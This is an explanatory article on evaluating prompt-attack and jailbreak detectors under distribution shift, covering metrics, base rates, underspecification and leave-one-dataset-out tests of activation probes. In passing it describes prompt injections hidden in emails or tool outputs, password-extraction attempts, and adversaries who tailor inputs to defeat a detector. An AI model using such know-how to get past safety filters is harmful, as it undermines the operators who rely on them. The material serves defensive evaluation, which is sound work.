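# Evaluating detectors under distribution shift and adaptive adversaries

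## Detectors, thresholds and the ways their inputs change

A detector is a classifier that flags unwanted inputs. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, tools for spotting machine-written text and filters that screen requests to chatbots. Developers usually test a detector on data that resembles its training data. Once it is in use, its inputs drift away from that data, which statisticians call distribution shift or dataset shift. Some of the change is deliberate, because people alter what they send to get past the detector. Evaluating detectors under these conditions draws on statistics and computer security, which share a small vocabulary of scores, thresholds and error rates.

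### From an input to a decision

A company that runs a chatbot on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, may put a filter in front of the model to catch attacks. Most prompts are harmless, but a few contain jailbreaks, which try to make the model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, or prompt injections, which slip new instructions to the model, often inside an email or web page that it reads for a user. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for such filters, describes the filter as a gateway that blocks whatever it classifies as malicious and forwards the rest unchanged. The filter can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking a user who meant no harm.

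The simplest filter that Shire and Kim trained counts the words and two-word phrases in a prompt, discounts those that appear in many prompts, multiplies each count by a weight fitted on labelled examples, and adds up the results. A logistic function then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Words with large weights towards "attack" included "disregard" (5.2), "system" (5.1) and "instructions" (4.5), so a prompt full of them scores high and a request for a soup recipe scores low. Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on a separate validation set and kept the one that gave the best F1, a summary metric defined below. For this filter, that threshold was 0.518.

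Other detectors replace the word counts with a neural network, or read the internal activity of the model they guard, but they still produce a score and compare it with a threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the score of a prompt x as s(x; R), where R is the reference data that shaped the scoring. They set the threshold τ using a separate collection C of harmless prompts. If the operator is willing to flag a share α of harmless prompts, τ is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in C, and the filter flags x whenever s(x; R) > τ. With α at 1% and 1,000 prompts in C, about ten prompts in C score above τ.

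The size of C affects how much the threshold depends on individual scores. *PVDetector* (2026), which describes a detector for single-purpose AI agents, sets the threshold from 100 randomly chosen harmless queries so that it flags at most 1% of them. The one or two highest scores in that sample therefore determine the threshold.

Changing the threshold cannot fix every bad score. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran detectors on the outputs of the software tools that AI agents use. One detector, PIGuard, scored a banking tool's message, "Password updated.", at 1.00, so no usable threshold would let it through.

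### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose the filter receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, and flags 80 of the attacks and 45 harmless prompts. That makes 80 true positives (TP), 20 false negatives (FN), 45 false positives (FP) and 855 true negatives (TN). The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all inputs | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |
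| True-positive rate (TPR), also recall or detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 225 = 0.71 |

Every figure in the table applies to one threshold. Raising the threshold makes the filter flag fewer prompts of both kinds, so TPR and FPR tend to fall together. A threshold's operating point is the pair of TPR and FPR it produces.

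AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless inputs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

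A detector can rank most attacks above most harmless prompts and still miss many attacks at its chosen threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector on a family of jailbreaks against Llama-2 and measured an AUROC of 0.942. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the detector caught only 11.4% of the jailbreaks. Lowering the threshold raised the actual FPR from 5.4% to 7.6%, and the detector then caught all of them. The jailbreaks had scored higher than most harmless prompts, but most of their scores were clustered just below the original threshold. This is a threshold failure, which moving the threshold can fix. In a ranking failure, attacks no longer score above harmless prompts, so no threshold helps. Many evaluations therefore report the TPR at a chosen low FPR. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), for example, reports it at FPRs of 1%, 5% and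 10%.

F1 has a different weakness because it depends on the threshold and on the share of attacks in the test set. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that at a fixed threshold of 0.5, recall was close to 1 almost everywhere while the FPR varied with document length, and concluded that F1 there measured threshold placement instead of detection quality. Attacks made up 88.2% of the pooled test set in *From Detection to Decision* (2026), so a filter that flagged every input would have a precision of 88.2% and an F1 of 0.94.

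A detector is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. Among all inputs that receive a score of 0.8, 80% must be positive, and the same must hold for every other score (Moreo, 2025, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*). A calibrated detector can still be useless. In the example above, a filter that gave every prompt a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the prompts are attacks, but it would not distinguish attacks from other prompts.

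Two common measures of calibration are the expected calibration error and the Brier score. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between confidence and observed accuracy across them. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues point out that the choice of bins can affect the expected calibration error (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025). Papers on detectors also use "calibrating" to mean choosing a threshold.

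### When attacks are rare

If 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are attacks, a filter that never flags anything classifies 999,900 prompts correctly, so its accuracy is 99.99%. A filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 90 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms. Its accuracy is 99.0%, lower than the first filter's. Its precision is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%, so a person checking the flags would read about 112 prompts for each real attack.

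Writing π for the share of attacks, Bayes' theorem gives the general relation:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

When π is tiny, the FPR term is much larger than the other one. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks at a TPR of 90%, the FPR would have to drop to about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000.

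*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument for systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the detector caught all 20 of those records, a third of its alarms would be false at an FPR of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop checking them. The frequencies were guesses, but the conclusion holds whenever attacks are this rare.

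*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuited to the application.

Operators of real systems work at much lower rates than 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe filters that the AI company Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks. They set thresholds in two development versions to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run. That is 500 flags per million exchanges, against 3,800 for the previous generation. (A flag rate includes any genuine attacks, so it sits slightly above the FPR.)

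A detector's FPR also depends on what counts as one input. Some detectors split a long document into windows and flag the document if any window scores above the threshold. If each window has an FPR of p and the errors are independent, the detector falsely flags a harmless document of N windows with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* applies this to a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where an FPR of 1% per window becomes 98% per document.

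### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians treat inputs X and labels Y as draws from a joint distribution, which factors as P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y). The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, when a company adds a programming assistant, a filter built on customers' questions starts to receive source code. New wordings of old attacks are also covariate shift.

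In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the share of attacks changes (P(Y)), but attacks and harmless prompts each look the same as before (P(X|Y)). For example, attacks might go from one prompt in 10,000 to one in 100 after a popular forum links to the chatbot. Moreo points out that TPR and FPR do not change, because the score is a fixed function of the input and so the scores within each class keep their distribution. AUROC does not change either, for the same reason.

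Precision falls sharply as attacks become rarer. Shire and Kim calculated that, at an unchanged operating point, their best detector's precision would be 0.893 with 90 harmless prompts for every 10 attacks, 0.431 at 99 to 1, and 0.070 at 999 to 1. Calibration also depends on how common attacks are. If a filter is calibrated on a test set that is half attacks, a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of an attack in that set. In traffic with one attack per 10,000 prompts, the same score means a chance of about 1%.

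In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, so the same input can come to have a different label. Suppose the company lets users ask for the chatbot's hidden instructions, then declares them confidential. The same prompts keep arriving, but some that were harmless before now count as attacks. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen where the classes depend on a frame of reference, which for a filter is the operator's policy. A pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so detecting it requires labelling new examples.

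Real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming covariate shift alone or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that includes both. The chest X-ray collections that Roschewitz and colleagues used differ in scanner, patient population and disease prevalence at once. A filter moved to a new product probably also faces new topics and a new attack rate at the same time.

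### Drift and response

The names for types of shift describe what changed but not why. Some changes would have happened without the detector. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. They observe that ordinary requests may change as users get used to what a chatbot can do. Other changes are responses to a defence. As developers improve safety training, attackers look for new jailbreak templates, and successful ones spread through social platforms.

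An adaptive adversary changes inputs in response to the particular detector under test. Piet and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker does not know about the detector or does not tailor a jailbreak to it. Their data can therefore include people reacting to the chatbots' own safeguards, but not to the detector.

The distinction between drift and response determines what a dataset can show about a detector. For drift, a fresh sample of traffic shows how well the detector is performing. For response, no sample collected in advance contains the right inputs, because attackers change what they send depending on the detector they face. Liu therefore treats detection rates on ready-made benchmark attacks as upper bounds. Response can also take the form of any ordinary shift. For example, Arp and colleagues mention that changes in adversaries' behaviour can alter the ratio between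 classes, which is label shift.

### Four questions that define an evaluation mode

A TPR or an AUROC means little unless the reader knows the conditions under which it was measured. The answers to four questions specify those conditions, and each set of answers defines an evaluation mode.

1. What data trained the detector? This includes any reference data that shapes its scores. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark that an earlier comparison had used to judge PIGuard effective.
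2. What data set the threshold? Liu picked thresholds on the same harmless inputs that then measured the detectors, and says that this favours them, since a real operator has to choose in advance. Shire and Kim fixed the thresholds of the detectors they trained on validation data before touching the stress tests.
3. What data tests the detector? The answer covers where the attacks came from and where the harmless inputs came from, which are often different places.
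4. May anyone respond to the detector, and with what knowledge of it?

In the answers, source data means the data that a developer built the detector on, and target data means the new data it meets later. A frozen detector keeps its scores and its threshold unchanged when it meets target data. The main modes are these:

- In-distribution test: the same sources supply separate examples for training, threshold and test, and nobody responds.
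- Unseen-source test: at least one source of data stays out of training and appears only in the test.
- Fixed-threshold test: a frozen detector, with a threshold from source data, runs on target data.
- Few-shot recalibration: a small number of labelled target examples reset the threshold or refit part of the detector before the test.
- Harmless-input test: the test set contains only harmless inputs, often ones that resemble attacks, and measures the FPR.
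- Adaptive test: an adversary changes inputs in response to the detector.
- Test with updating: the detector retrains or moves its threshold while inputs arrive, so the answers to the first two questions change during the test.

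## Why detectors with equal test scores can differ in robustness

Two detectors can get the same score on an in-distribution test while relying on different features of the input. If those features nearly always occur together in the source data, the test won't reveal this difference. In the target data, the features may no longer occur together, and then one detector keeps working while the other fails.

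### Two cues, one score

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled prompts, half of them attacks, and two cues separate the attacks from the harmless prompts. The first cue is meaning, since attacks ask the chatbot to drop its instructions or produce something forbidden. The second is formatting. Most of the attacks came from a forum where people post them as long blocks with headings and capital letters, while most of the harmless prompts are a plain sentence or two. Each cue is right 96% of the time on both attacks and harmless prompts, and their errors are independent. A detector that uses only meaning and a detector that uses only formatting therefore both score 96%.

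The developer then applies both detectors to a new source, an office assistant. Staff paste in formatted reports about as often as they type plain questions, and attackers also mix the two styles, so formatting now predicts the correct label only half the time. The meaning detector's accuracy stays at 96%, while the formatting detector's drops to 50%. The formatting detector's TPR and FPR are both 50%, which makes this a ranking failure.

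A larger test set from the original source would not have revealed the difference in robustness, because it would only measure the same 96% accuracy more precisely. The detectors differ only on inputs where the cues disagree, which make up 7.7% of the source data (2 × 0.96 × 0.04), and each detector is right on half of those.

A trained detector will often mix the cues. Take one that goes along with both when they agree and, when they disagree, follows meaning a share w of the time. Its accuracy is:

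source accuracy = 0.9216 + 0.0384w + 0.0384(1 − w) = 0.96

target accuracy = 0.48 + 0.48w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.50 + 0.46w

The first term in each line is the chance that both cues are right. The other two terms cover inputs where only meaning or only formatting is right. Because w cancels out of the source accuracy, the detector's accuracy on the target data could be anywhere between 50% and 96%, and the developer couldn't tell from the source accuracy. Real prompt classifiers run a similar risk, because *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the signals identifying a dataset overlap with those marking a prompt as malicious.

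### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general account of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline, meaning the model design, training set and fitting procedure, is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Because the pipeline selects predictors only by their held-out performance, arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights, determine which of them it returns. If these predictors rely on different cues, those choices also determine how the returned predictor behaves on data from a different distribution.

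One of the paper's examples uses the standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Setting β to 0.5 and D to 5 gives 0.3 per day, and so does setting β to 0.4 and D to 10. Both settings therefore fit early case counts equally well, but the first forecast peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%.

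Underspecification differs from a conflict between the source data and the task. As an example of such a conflict, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model on the source data had to use it, and retraining would have reproduced the defect. In an underspecified pipeline, retraining with a new seed changes the model's behaviour, so a developer can check for underspecification by training the same detector with several seeds and comparing the copies on shifted data.

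D'Amour and colleagues tested image classifiers this way. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a single pretrained version. They then tested all the copies on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

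| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The evidence for underspecification is the spread in accuracy between copies, not the fall in the mean, which affects every copy. For ResNet-50 under pixelation, the spread is about 24 times as large as on the standard test. Accuracies within two standard deviations of the mean range from about 15% to 24%, for networks that nobody could have told apart beforehand. The spread is much smaller on ObjectNet, so how much the seed matters depends heavily on the shift. Even there, copies with similar overall accuracy can differ on individual images, and two copies of ResNet-50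 gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of standard ones.

The paper uses the term stress test for an evaluation that probes which cues a predictor relies on, and it describes three kinds:

- A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature and compares performance across the groups. For a prompt filter, the groups could be plain and formatted prompts.
- A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, as the pixelated photographs do.
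- A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Stripping the headings from an attack would expose the formatting detector immediately.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them did well on the standard test, with ratings that correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then ran a contrastive test, comparing sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The models' association between professions and gender had a correlation of 0.7 with US employment figures in some versions, but only 0.3 in others.

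In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) propose a way to measure underspecification. They take the largest set of models that all have low error on the training and validation data but make distinct predictions on shifted data. The degree of underspecification is the share of all possible models, by volume, that belong to this set. They conclude that developers can't use in-distribution accuracy to select the most robust model unless they add an assumption about which cues will stay predictive under shift.

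### Accuracy on the line

A large body of evidence points the other way. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and measured each one on source data and on target data. The models ranged from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to modern neural networks. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line:

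Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, which stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracies bunch together. With a slope a of 0.7 and an offset b of 0, models with source accuracies of 90%, 96% and 99% would get 81.5%, 89.0% and 94.8% on the target data. All three would lose accuracy but keep their ranking, and two models with equal source accuracy would also have equal target accuracy.

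Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the line explained 99.7% of the variance in transformed accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. The figure was 99.6% for 219 ImageNet models on a new ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing the network size, training length or amount of source data moved models along the same line.

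If such a line holds for detectors, the developer can choose the one with the best in-distribution score and expect it to be the best after the shift too. The line also gives a baseline for claims of robustness. A new training method that raises accuracy both in distribution and after the shift may only move the model along the line, so Miller and colleagues recommend checking whether it puts the model above the line.

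They also give a simplified model that produces a line. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the classifier is linear. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. The transformed accuracies then follow a line with slope α/γ, and deviations from it shrink in proportion to 1/√d. In many dimensions, a random push is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses, so it does little harm to any given classifier.

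The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a direction that lowers its accuracy, and Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship can then fail to hold. The two-cue example violates the same requirement without an adversary, because the shift happens to change the one feature that the formatting detector depends on.

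The tight lines and the spread between ResNet-50 copies are compatible because the two studies compare different ranges of source accuracy. Miller and colleagues compared models with widely different source accuracies, and a line can explain nearly all of the variation in those models' accuracy under shift. D'Amour and colleagues held source accuracy almost constant and examined the differences that remained under shift. A developer choosing between a poor detector and a good one is making the first kind of comparison, while choosing between two leading detectors that both score 96% is closer to the second.

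### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, the clearest of which involves detectors that flag tumour in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy on images from a hospital absent from training ranged from about 50% to 95%. That is nearly the whole range in the two-cue example, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue, much as sources of prompts differ in formatting.

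In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined Camelyon17 more closely by refitting the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten seeds and for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, versions with slightly higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Inverse patterns also appeared, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. The researchers argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because they sampled too narrow a range of models. When they plotted all the networks together but kept only the versions with ten passes, the points formed a vertical line and the inverse pattern was no longer visible.

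A small change to the two-cue example produces the same conflict as in the surgical-ink case. If formatting is right 98% of the time in the source data and meaning is still right 96% of the time, source accuracy becomes 0.98 − 0.02w, while target accuracy stays at 0.50 + 0.46w. Each percentage point gained on the source data now lowers target accuracy by 23 points, so the detector with the best test score has the lowest target accuracy.

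Teney and colleagues describe five patterns that can appear when target accuracy is plotted against source accuracy:

| Pattern | Their interpretation | Use of the source score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising line | Mild shift | Ranks models correctly |
| Vertical line | Underspecification | Cannot separate the models |
| Flat line at low target accuracy | Severe shift | No model transfers well |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a harder task | Little use for ranking |
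| Falling line | Training objective conflicts with the goal | Ranks models in the wrong order |

A positive correlation between source and target accuracy can also come from averaging over very different inputs. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 classifiers on chest X-rays and tested them on images from another hospital system. Across all 71,433 target images, the correlation was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset that minimized the correlation, and found 55,000 images on which it was −0.60. When they repeated the analysis for classifiers that detect toxic online comments, they found a negative correlation on 25,000 of 52,823 comments.

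The method is expected to find bad subsets because it searches for them, but Salaudeen and colleagues also checked the subsets on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images showed only a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Subset size also varied a lot, and on one collection of photographs and drawings the subset covered only 6% of the target data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that the lines are an artefact of test sets that leave out harmful shifts in misleading cues.

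Broken models can also create a linear relationship between source and target accuracy. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained classifiers to predict income from census records that a language model had converted into lists of numbers. Many of the classifiers collapsed and gave the same answer for every person, which could inflate the correlation between source and target accuracy. A prompt filter can collapse in the same way by never flagging anything. Its accuracy is then 90% where a tenth of prompts are attacks and 95% where a twentieth are, whatever the attacks look like. If half the filters in a plot collapse like this, they all fall on the same point, and a line from that point to the cluster of working filters can fit well without predicting anything about the working ones.

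*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studied methods that flag unfamiliar images using an image classifier's internal activity or outputs. It found that detection improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, then declined as accuracy rose further. Some of the training techniques that raise accuracy also made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to separate.

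### From one shifted test set to another

If source accuracy is not a safe guide, a developer might add a shifted test set and rank detectors by their performance on it. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) offers some support for this. It found that classification error on the source data was the best in-distribution predictor of error after a shift, but that error on other shifted datasets was a better predictor.

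More recent results are less encouraging. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to apply 14 changes of style and weather to pictures, each at five levels of severity. Snow, for example, ranged from a light fall to a layer that covered the object. The rankings of the more than 40 classifiers tested changed with both the type and the severity of the shift. A classifier that leads in light snow may fall behind in heavy snow, so choosing a model from a test at one level can lead to the wrong choice for another. The benchmark also records each image's failure point, the lowest severity at which a classifier gets it wrong. These failure points show whether performance declines gradually or suddenly, which an average over all levels would hide.

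Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied whether success on one shifted test set predicts success on another. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on small samples from one dataset and tested them on seven others.

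The researchers used a partial correlation between accuracies on two shifted test sets, which removes the effect of in-domain accuracy. A plain correlation would be misleading, because a model that gets better at the task in general will probably improve on both sets. They saved checkpoints of each model during fine-tuning and tested every checkpoint on all the test sets. For each shifted test set, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from in-domain accuracy, and subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy. This residual is positive when a checkpoint does better than its in-domain accuracy would suggest. The partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals on the two shifted test sets.

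The made-up figures below show how much difference this can make. They use straight lines for the predictions.

| In-domain accuracy | Test A: actual | Test A: predicted | Residual | Test B: actual | Test B: predicted | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 60 | 58 | +2 | 54 | 55 | −1 |
| 70 | 62 | 64 | −2 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| 80 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| 90 | 78 | 76 | +2 | 67 | 70 | −3 |

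Performance on A and B has a correlation of 0.75 across checkpoints, but the partial correlation controlling for in-domain accuracy is −0.67. Checkpoints that do better on A than their in-domain accuracy predicts therefore tend to do worse than predicted on B.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the real data. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. Which model looked more robust also depended on the test set. After training on the dataset SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% in-domain and the largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0%. On SciTail, a set of science questions, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 60.7%. On PAWS, which tests pairs of sentences with very similar wording, OLMo2 scored 69.6% and OPT 49.7%, which is no better than chance.

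The study covers one task, models of up to 32 billion parameters and training samples of at most 128 examples. It computes correlations across checkpoints of the same model, while *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* compared different models, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. A second shifted test set probably helps to rule out models that are weak everywhere, but it is much less reliable for choosing between models that are equally good in-domain.

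### When one figure is enough

A single test score is enough if the detector will only ever see data from the same distribution as its test set. It can also rank detectors after a mild shift if someone has already fitted a line relating scores before and after a similar shift, using labelled target data and similarly trained models. But most of the evidence for such lines concerns the accuracy of image classifiers, whereas a filter that may flag only one harmless prompt in 1,000 depends on the most extreme scores. At that limit, a detector with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate.

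Checking whether a line holds requires labels from the target data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that try to predict a model's accuracy without such labels, for example from its confidence or from how often different models agree. Across 1,444 models and 29 datasets, most methods did well on artificial distortions such as added noise but generally failed on natural shifts.

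A single test score is not enough to choose a detector when the leading detectors are nearly tied, when the source data contain a cue that other sources may lack, when failures on a small group of inputs matter, or when people can change their inputs in response to the detector. A few labelled prompts from the new source can be enough to break a tie, though. In the two-cue example, 20 would probably be enough, since the meaning detector would get about 19 right and the formatting detector about 10.

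## Testing on data sources the detector has never seen

A developer who has no labelled data from a future source can run an unseen-source test, which simulates a new source by holding back an existing one for testing.

### Random splits and left-out datasets

Suppose a developer has collected prompts from 18 public datasets. The usual procedure, five-fold cross-validation, shuffles all the prompts together and splits them into five equal parts. The developer trains the detector on four parts and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been the test set. The test prompts are always left out of training, but they come from the same datasets as the training prompts. If one dataset holds 10,000 business emails, the detector trains on about 8,000 of them each time and is tested on the other 2,000.

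This gives the detector a way to score well without recognising attacks. Some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so the detector can label their prompts by identifying which dataset each came from. *When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, uses a collection in which 11 datasets each have only one label. Going by the datasets' published sizes and attack shares, a detector that only identified the dataset and scored each prompt by that dataset's share of attacks would have an AUROC of about 0.97 on a random split. Always picking the dataset's majority label would be right about 90% of the time.

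Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) closes off this route. For K datasets, the developer trains K detectors, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each detector on the dataset it missed:

LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i)

Here D is the full collection, D_i is the left-out dataset, f_{D∖D_i} is the detector trained on everything else, and Metric is accuracy, AUROC or any other measure. When the business emails are left out, for example, the detector has to classify them using only what it learned from the other datasets.

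Keeping near-duplicate prompts on the same side of the train-test split is a middle option between splitting by single prompts and leaving out whole datasets. It stops a lightly edited training prompt from appearing in the test set, but the detector still trains on prompts from every dataset. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation on 16 public benchmarks, uses all three methods.

### The gap in prompt-attack detectors

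Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. The detectors are linear probes. They take as input a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe takes 4,096 activations from the last layer at the end of the user's message, multiplies each by a fitted weight and turns the sum into a score. Two datasets share a password task, so Fomin merged them and left out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

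| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model are 16.9 points apart. For Llama, the share of attack-and-harmless pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The official test files that come with six of the datasets didn't expose the problem either. The probe's AUROC on them was 0.997, because they come from the same sources as the training data.

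The accuracy loss varies a lot between datasets. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on the six official test files and on the same datasets when they are left out of training. The two columns use different samples, so small differences between them mean little.

| Dataset | Official test file | Dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
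| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (mixed injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

A good result on one model does not carry over to another either. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the malicious instruction is in a tool's output, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none. Even with the same Llama model, reading the activations four tokens later cut detection on LLMail, a set of email injections, from 71% to 29%.

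### What the detectors learned about their sources

To see what the probes relied on, Fomin trained another probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play. The coefficient-retention measure then checks how far each feature's weight depends on any single dataset:

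r_j = min over i of (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

In this formula, w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training on all but dataset i. If a weight of 4.0 becomes 3.8, 3.6 and 0.8 when each of three datasets is left out in turn, the feature's retention is 0.8 / 4.0, or 0.2. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. These shares depend on the cut-off, and Llama's is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts barely separated attacks from harmless prompts and mostly reflected which dataset a prompt came from. The other six did separate them, but only because of which datasets were included.

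However, a feature that detects real attacks could also have low retention. Six of the shortcuts trace back to Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks, so a feature that responds to real attempts at password extraction would also lose its weight without Mosscap. Removing all 14 shortcuts only lowered average AUROC within the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

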